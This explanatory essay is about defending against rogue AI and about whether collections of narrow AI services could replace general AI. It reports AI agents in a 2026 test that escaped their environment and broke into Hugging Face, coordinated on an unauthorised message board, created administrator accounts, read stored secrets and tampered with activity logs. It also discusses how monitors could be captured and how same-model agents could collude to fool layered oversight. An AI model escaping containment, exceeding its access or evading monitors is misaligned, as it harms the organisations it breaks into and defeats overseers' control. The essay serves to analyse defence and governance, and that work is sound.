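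Governments have since found a more careful way to clean infected computers. In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted spyware called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers, with a court's permission. The FBI's tool didn't spread by itself, so it didn't congest networks as the Welchia worm did. But the work took months and depended on a deletion command already built into PlugX, which a rogue AI is unlikely to have.

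### How people stopped OpenAI's agents

The best test so far of defence against capable agents was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a set of difficult hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models' agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

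OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff let the test continue |
| 11 July | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has found and removed an intruder |
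| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. The company's monitoring software uses a large language model to sort important signals from routine ones, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a combination of these signals revealed the attack. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had got in on the previous Saturday, so they probably had about two days before anyone noticed. They needed less than 13 hours to go from a single process to administrator access on several groups of servers.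 Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

Staff cleaned up by conventional means, repairing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. To work out what the intruder had done, they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the event records contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, a general model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and they estimate that this took hours instead of days. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

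OpenAI took much longer, discovering only nine days after the agents reached Hugging Face's servers that they were its own. On 20 July its staff stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 file stores they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI could switch off the models controlling the agents because they were still running on its own machines. The attack therefore fell well short of the situation Vermeer considered, in which the AI runs on computers that its developers don't control.

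A hunter/killer AI wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's main failure either. Axios reports that in May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board again, and they decided that the test didn't need to stop. The monitoring tool worked that day, but staff wouldn't have sent a hunter/killer AI after agents they considered harmless.

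Other incidents in 2026 are less informative about defence. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several, including Claude models that got into three organisations' systems between April and July, a Gemini model that got into three companies' systems in May, and an OpenAI agent that accessed an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June. Most began as tests with faulty barriers. Anthropic disclosed its cases only after the attack on Hugging Face, so the public heard of the earliest ones about three months late, although the organisations may have known sooner.

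None of these systems seems to have spread copies of itself around the world. But in a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). Amodei was arguing for slower AI development, and other experts may well disagree with his forecast. If he is right, people would have very little time to design a hunter from scratch.

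### A digital immune system

One answer to the shortage of time is to keep defences running constantly, in what Nouri in 2025 called a "digital immune system". IBM had used that name in the 1990s for a system to fight computer viruses. A customer's computer sent any suspicious file to a central laboratory, where software analysed it and produced a cure that IBM could then distribute to other customers. A version for rogue AI might watch for unusual behaviour on millions of computers, isolate the affected ones and warn the rest.

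The owners install such a system themselves, so it avoids the hunter's worst feature, which is having to break in. Many of its parts could also be narrow. For example, a detector can flag an account that copies far more data than usual without determining whether the account belongs to a thief or an AI.

A detector also has a statistical advantage, because breaking into an organisation usually takes several steps and the detector might catch any of them. If an attack takes ten steps and each has an independent 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 89%. A capable attacker would try to make the alarms less independent, for instance by disabling the detector at the first step.

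False alarms make defence harder. If a million computers each produce one false alarm a year, that makes about 2,700 a day. People can't carefully investigate them all, and automatically isolating every suspicious computer would disconnect that many healthy ones a day, including some in hospitals and power stations. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, with no attacker involved. It caused so much damage because security programs need deep access to the computers they protect.

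That access also makes these programs worth capturing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. OpenAI's monitoring still raised the alarm on 19 July. But an attacker that took over a worldwide immune system could stop it detecting attacks, or use it to lock its owners out of their own computers. A captured hunter/killer AI would be worse, because it would already know how to break into new systems.

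### Hardening

Operators can also harden their computers against attack by repairing flaws, removing unnecessary connections and keeping backups that no network can reach. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a different RAND paper, which expresses optimism that people can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure even from a future superintelligence. The essay points out that, if this worked, the infrastructure would resist an escaped AI as well as one acting for a criminal, a hostile government or a company trying to seize power. Hardening would also make freely available models less dangerous, which containing one company's model can't do.

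The usual objection is that defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a country has 1,000 important systems and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, the chance that all of them are safe is about 1 in 23,000. But if operators keep the systems separate, the attacker can expect to get into about 10 of them, and the country can probably survive losing a few water pumps or a regional payment network.

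General AI systems may shift this balance either way. Since the attack, OpenAI has used its own models to search its infrastructure for flaws, and a defender who can examine private code has a head start over an outsider. But small water companies and hospitals often run old equipment that they can't easily replace, even if someone finds its flaws quickly. Repairing software also does little to stop an AI that bribes or tricks an employee into letting it in.

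### Knowing what to attack

Before a government can release a program to hunt an escaped AI system, it has to know that one has escaped. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, starting in spring 2025, in which RAND tested how people would handle this problem. Fifty players, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, acted as the president's senior security advisers.

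The exercise had two stages. In the first, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In the first stage, the players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed:

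- If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

The United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking China for close cooperation, so the players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down only the most vulnerable systems, but they didn't know which ones those were and doubted the government could do it.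 Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as they had in the second stage.

RAND wrote the scenario, and most of the players were analysts who already worked on such questions, so the exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what would work. The scenario also made the players' task easier by giving them a definite answer after a week.

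Identifying the real attacker in July 2026 took about as long. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model or whose it was. Four days later, staff at the two companies compared notes and found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Both companies were cooperating, and the agents hadn't completely erased the evidence of their activity, although Forlini reports that the agents put a lot of work into tampering with the records of their actions.

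In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and wrote that this "would be an international crisis". Identifying the model wouldn't have ended such a crisis, because American officials would still have had to work out whether anyone in China had ordered the attack.

People can also see a rogue AI where there isn't one. In November 2026, after technical failures at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that an unnamed contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligence was responsible. Mullin was 98% certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigators and the companies traced the failures to a router installation, a software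 bug and a shortage of network capacity.

A false alarm of this kind does little harm when officials can only talk about it. If they had a hunter program ready, they might feel pressure to release it before the investigators had finished, and it would start breaking into computers in other countries. The owners of those computers would see this as an American cyberattack, and they would be right unless their governments had agreed to it beforehand.

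## Could a collection of narrow systems take the place of a general one?

A collection of narrow systems could probably do most of the work of a general one, but only if some of its parts could interpret unfamiliar requests, divide up the work and develop new skills. The collection as a whole would then have general competence. It might still be safer than a single general agent, because people could inspect what its parts send each other and no part would need a goal beyond its own task. Using narrow AI to stop anyone from building general AI looks much harder, and would depend at least as much on governments as on software.

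### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described such a collection in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought separate services could together do everything that a single agent pursuing long-term goals might do, which was the form many people assumed advanced AI would take. Each service would perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate and another design circuits, while others develop new services, so the range of tasks can keep growing.

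He expected AI to speed up AI research in the same piecemeal way. Researchers would automate one part of their work after another, such as the search for better network designs, and no machine would have to rewrite itself. Developers could also test a finished service thoroughly before releasing it, because it would stay the same until they replaced it.

The services in Drexler's model have narrow aims and permissions, but some have broad training and competence. A translation service, for example, improves if it has learned some history, psychology and chemistry, but its job is still to translate. Drexler wrote that "comprehensive" in his model means the same as "general" in AGI. He was proposing a different way to organise general intelligence, and didn't claim that people could do without it.

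### One task, from request to product

Suppose a group of farmers wants a cheap irrigation pump. The stages below use this example to illustrate Drexler's outline of how AI services could handle engineering design.

| Stage | What happens | Competence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The farmers explain that they want a pump they can repair themselves | Broad: language, farming, what people leave unsaid |
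| Specification | A service turns this into 5,000 litres an hour, a price below $300 and parts that fit with hand tools | Broad, plus engineering |
| Design | One service proposes pumps, another simulates them and a third scores them, over and over | Narrow |
| Review | Competing services look for hazards and compare rival designs | Fairly broad |
| Choice | The farmers choose between a cheaper pump and a more durable one | Human |
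| Production | A factory makes the pumps, and reports of breakdowns go back to the developers | Mostly narrow |

No single part both plans and acts. The specification service sets the target, the design services search for a way to reach it, the farmers decide, and the factory carries out the decision. Drexler argued that none of these parts has the task of bringing about some state of the world. The simulator only has to calculate how water flows through a pump, and money or influence would not help with that.

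The farmers might want a ceramic bearing that no existing service can simulate. Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. A program could describe each task and service with a list of numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. To find the closest service, it would multiply the task's list by each service's list item by item, add up the results and pick the highest total. With only two numbers, the ceramic task might be (0.6, 0.8), a simulator for metal bearings (0.8, 0.6) and a translation service (1, 0). The simulator scores 0.96 and the translation service 0.6, so the task goes to the simulator. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers.

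If the best match can't do the job, the request goes to a service that develops new ones. It might take the simulator for metal bearings, train it further on data about ceramics, test it and add it to the collection. The first customer would have to wait and pay more, but later customers could use the new simulator immediately.

A collection of narrow services needs general competence in the service that interprets requests, in the program that assigns the work and, above all, in whatever fills gaps in what the collection can do. Without these parts, it would cover only the tasks that somebody had foreseen.

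### Defence against a rogue agent

Drexler didn't think his services would keep dangerous agents from appearing. A collection that can develop any service can also develop a general agent with goals of its own, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expected the services to come first, though, so that a rogue agent would face defenders with abilities similar to its own. In his view, the world could prepare as follows:

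1. AI services compete at inventing attacks and defences, in simulations that assume conditions favourable to the attacker.
2. Governments install the defences that work, with far more resources than any likely attacker, before a rogue agent exists.
3. Surveillance tracks the physical resources of anyone who might be a threat.
4. Security services block attacks using those resources.

This is more convincing than LeCun's second machine, because the defenders can prepare without opposition and aren't limited to equal resources. But it needs a lot of political agreement, since somebody has to be allowed to watch everyone else's laboratories and factories, and Drexler left open who that should be. Events so far also haven't followed the order he proposed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when nobody had built defences on anything like this scale.

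The defending services would also have to stay on the defenders' side. Drexler thought it would be easy to prevent AI systems from secretly cooperating if they differed in knowledge and roles, competed to find flaws in one another's proposals, and kept no memory of earlier dealings. The agents in the July attack, which ran on just two models and shared a message board, met hardly any of these conditions. The conditions may well prevent secret cooperation, but operators have to impose them, and running many copies of one model is cheaper than maintaining many different ones.

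### Tools and agents

Another way to limit an AI is to have a person decide whether to act on its output. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool only displays the result, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent takes the action itself, as a self-driving car does.

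The distinction between tools and agents is separate from the one between narrow and general systems. A share-trading program is narrow but acts by itself, and a general chatbot may only answer questions. Drexler's collection could include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence. The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and a computer does everything else *s* times as fast as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

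1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *h* at 50%, a computer 10 times as fast makes the process only 1.8 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one makes it only twice as fast. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. People may also start to make the results worse. In chess matches between teams of people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves, and later picked from the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

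Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system to learn and think, because it can choose which data to collect and how to use its computing time. For example, if a material fails at some whole number of degrees between 1 and 1,000, a system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the temperature in 10 tests, while one that must choose all its tests in advance needs 999. A person could choose each test instead, but waiting for them would slow the process again.

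Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also leaves out the resources needed for training, and Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models have since learned a great deal by predicting text, without acting. This makes powerful tools possible, but developers can easily turn them into agents by adding software that carries out a model's suggestions.

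A tool's advice could lead its owner in the same direction. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking a tool for the best plan that the owner's resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

Drexler answered that speed decides only some contests. A missile defence system can't wait for a person, but governments revise their long-term strategies over years. An AI that could make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options, so leaders would have little reason to give up the final choice. Even a strategy that people chose slowly could include very fast responses. For example, a general could approve a plan in May that a computer triggers within a second in June.

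That seems right for governments' most important decisions, but less so for ordinary companies. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) pointed out that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's strategic advice. The company's separate systems might then merge into one that makes the decisions and acts on them, perhaps with the open-ended goal of maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other scenarios.

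### The difficulty of splitting up work

Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Many complex tasks don't split neatly. As Ngo wrote his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that an advanced AI might consist of modules, like the lobes of a brain. But he expected modules that develop freely during training to do better than ones whose jobs and connections people have to specify or understand. If people can't understand the connections,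 the collection loses much of its safety advantage.

People also use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If legal, medical and design services all need to reason, read and plan, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once and share them. Ngo thought the resulting system would be the kind of AGI that people usually worry about, especially if it could also learn new tasks quickly.

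Finally, something has to combine the services. The farmers' pump followed a standard sequence, but an overseer that could handle any request would need to understand the world broadly and follow complicated plans for a long time. If it had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would probably have split the overseer into bounded services too. Whether that would work depends on how well such tasks can be divided.

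Large language models have strengthened Ngo's argument about shared abilities. In a 2023 update to *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened, but didn't destroy, his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated. Developers still adapted general models to particular jobs, and the models' breadth had made this easier. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable than collections of systems, but he thought somebody would probably build unified agents anyway.

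### When the collection becomes general

A collection can become general without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call the result a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that can together do what a general system does although none of them can do so alone. They give the example of a report on a company's finances:

- Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
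- Agent B searches for news and the company's official filings.
- Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and profit.
- Agent D writes and runs a program to analyse the trends.
- Agent A combines the results into a report.

Only the group can produce the report. A group that can do this for one kind of document is still narrow, but its range grows as more agents join and as agent A gets better at finding and combining them. This growth could be gradual, or it could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better program for assigning work to existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues think a central organiser may not be necessary, because agents could find and pay one another directly. Some of the specialists could also be people, who might, for example, do the physical work while the AI agents set the objectives.

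A collection of narrow systems might take the place of a general one without anyone noticing at first. Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents from many companies has no single developer and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

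If we classify systems by the range of work they can do for a user, a successful version of Drexler's collection is a general system. Its success therefore wouldn't show that narrow systems can beat general ones on their own. Likewise, a collection with enough skills to fight a rogue AI over software, money and persuasion would itself be a general system, even though its parts are narrow.

The collection can still differ from a single agent in its goals. Suppose that three services rank three pumps, A, B and C, one by price, one by durability and one by ease of repair:

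| Service | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Durability | B | C | A |
| Ease of repair | C | A | B |

If the majority decides, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. So even if every service has consistent preferences, the collection needn't behave like an agent that maximises anything. Drexler made the same point in general terms.

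However, a system without a single goal can still do harm, as a stock market does in a crash. Tomašev and colleagues list collusion and coordination failures among the dangers, and note that responsibility may be hard to establish when many agents each contributed a little. They propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer independently missed 10% of dangerous events, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But if the agents and their monitors all ran on the same model, a trick that fooled one might fool the others, and the share of events that got past all four layers could be much closer to one in ten.

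### The division of labour

Adam Smith made the economic case for specialists in 1776. He described how ten men in a small workshop, each doing between one and three of the steps, could make 48,000 pins a day. He thought they could not have made 20 each if they had worked separately. He reasoned that a worker who repeats one step gets better at it, loses no time changing jobs, and may think of a machine to do it faster.

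Only part of this carries over to AI. Every copy of a trained program has the skill of the original, and a computer can often change jobs within seconds. Drexler expected specialisation because many subjects have little to do with one another. A system can learn organic chemistry without learning financial management, so developers can train separate systems at the same time.

Tomašev and colleagues add that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This would create demand for many specialised models, plus software that sends each task to a suitable one. They argue this from general economic principles and don't measure how often a specialised model is cheaper when the cost of building it is included.

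David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, published in 1817, seems to offer even the weakest system a place. Consider two systems that can do the same two jobs:

| System | Reports per hour | Translations per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large general system | 20 | 40 |
| Small system | 1 | 10 |

The large system is better at both jobs. Suppose a client needs 200 translations and as many reports as possible, and each system has 10 hours. Alone, the large system spends 5 hours on the translations and writes 100 reports in the other 5. If the small system does 100 of the translations, the large one finishes the rest in 2.5 hours and can write 150 reports. The small system is most useful translating because it gives up 10 translations for each report it writes, while the large system gives up only 2.

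But this depends on the large system having only 10 hours. The client can start a second copy of a program, whereas a country can't double its workforce overnight. If a copy of the large system costs $2 an hour to run, its translations cost 5 cents each, and the small system is worth using only if it costs less than 50 cents an hour. The same reasoning applies if computer chips are scarce. The owner of the chips would compare how many translations each system produces per chip, and would choose the small system only if it needed less than a quarter of the large system's computing power. When the large system can be copied cheaply, comparative advantage no longer guarantees a narrow system a role. The narrow system has to do the work at a lower cost, which it can easily do if it is small enough.

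Dividing the work among specialists also adds expense and errors. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each costs 1 cent with a specialist or 5 cents with a general model. The specialists need nine hand-offs, and at each one a program has to convert and check the results. At 3 cents per hand-off, the specialists cost 37 cents in total and the general model costs 50. At 5 cents per hand-off, the specialists cost 55 cents, which is more than the general model. A 2% chance of a misunderstanding at each hand-off would also spoil about 17% of jobs.

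Tomašev and colleagues expect these costs to determine how quickly a patchwork AGI could emerge. Companies often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, as they did with electricity, and this could keep the networks small for years. Shared standards could speed up their growth. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a common way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a common way to work together. If connecting agents became almost free, the networks might grow faster than anyone could make them safe.

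### Small models and what organisations use

Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA argued for using specialised models inside agent systems in "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" (2025). An agent program may call a language model hundreds of times, often for routine tasks such as filling in a form or choosing a command. Belcak and colleagues estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They looked at three open-source agent programs and judged that small models could reliably handle 40% to 70% of the calls, but they did not convert the programs to test this.

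If 60% of equally expensive calls move to a model that costs a twentieth as much, the total bill falls by 57%, but about 93% of what remains still pays for the general model. The design also keeps the general model for the hardest calls, including decisions about what to do next. Small models handle the routine work under its direction, so the design is closer to a cheaper general system than to a replacement for one.

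The systems organisations used in 2026 also point to a mixture. Doctors turned to OpenEvidence, an adapted language model, and Hugging Face used general models alongside conventional security tools. Work can also be divided without narrow systems, as with OpenAI's 1,200 agents, which were all copies of a general model. Surveys of how many firms use "agents" don't show which approach firms take, because the word can mean a single general model, a group of its copies or a chain of specialists. The individual cases suggest that organisations often specialise by giving a general model a particular job, and less often by building a system that can do only that job.

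### Could narrow AI make general AI unnecessary?

In his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human", Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that people build powerful tools but choose not to build AGI. He was mainly concerned about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre thought systems like these, along with general assistants under firm human control, could provide most of the benefits people want from AI.

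He suggested enforcing this partly through limits on computing. Developers could use no more than 10²⁷ operations to train a system and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach its limit after about 116 days. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also face strict liability for any harm.

Computing limits are easier to check than generality, but they don't measure it. A very large weather model might exceed the training limit and still be harmless, while ten models that each used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would all be legal even if together they formed a general system. A regulator would have to look at what the collection can do and what it is allowed to do without asking permission. This gets harder if the line between narrow AI and AGI blurs gradually. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected that without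 effective regulation, a messy series of small improvements would blur it in this way.

The main objection is that general systems are too profitable to give up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies are making their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling value, but this is less convincing for a customer who wants a machine to find out how to make money than for one who wants something definite, such as a translation or a pump. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

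Good narrow systems would reduce that pressure. If a company could earn $100 billion a year from general AI and $80 billion from the best legal alternatives, it would gain $20 billion a year by breaking the law. A 50% chance of a fine above $40 billion a year would outweigh that gain. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer partly because manufacturers had found substitutes. But this reasoning fails if general AI offers military superiority, since no fine will deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. Ngo thought people shouldn't rely on global coordination to prevent unified agents, because coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it.

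### Could narrow AI prevent general AI?

If persuasion and law aren't enough, somebody might use narrow AI to enforce a ban. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", a superintelligent system that would watch over the world and hold back dangerous technology. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that a superintelligent nanny would be hard to control. He looks for the simplest and safest AI that could do the job, and he thinks it would have to monitor and control the entire world.

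*Narrow AI Nanny* divides the problem into two steps. Somebody would first have to use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that no rival could resist. They would then have to turn this advantage into control tight enough to stop anyone from creating a superintelligence. Narrow systems could plausibly help with both steps, for instance by finding targets, breaking codes or analysing satellite images, but people would have to supply strategy and authority.

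Monitoring might be fairly easy at first, if a dangerous project needs 100,000 advanced chips and as much electricity as a town. It gets harder as methods improve. If the computing needed to build a dangerous system halves every year, the same project would need only about 100 chips after ten years, which would fit in an ordinary building. The nanny would have to become steadily more intrusive or stop people from publishing better methods.

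Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". He uses the term "pivotal act" for a drastic action that greatly reduces the danger, such as preventing anyone else from building a hostile AGI. He doesn't believe that there are any "weak pivotal acts", which *Summary of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities"* explains are acts one might hope to leave to an AI too weak to be dangerous. Stopping every laboratory and government in the world takes a lot of power, and he thinks that an AI with that much power can't be too weak to be dangerous.

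Let *u* be the least capability an AI needs to be decisive, and *v* the capability at which it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky claims that *u* is at least as high as *v*. But people can influence both. A government that already has police, satellites and control over chip factories needs less from an AI than a small group acting alone does, which lowers *u*. Isolating the AI and accepting only answers that people can check, such as formal proofs, raises *v*. This could leave a range of capability in which an AI is useful enough and still safe, but nobody has shown that this range exists, or that a government would stay within it during a crisis.

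Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the idea that a clever program could do the job by itself. It is weaker against a treaty that many governments enforce with the help of narrow systems, because people would then hold most of the power. But Turchin's plan begins with one side overpowering all the others. Rivals who saw this coming would have good reason to attack first, and if the plan succeeded, the people in charge of the nanny could use it to suppress anyone they chose.
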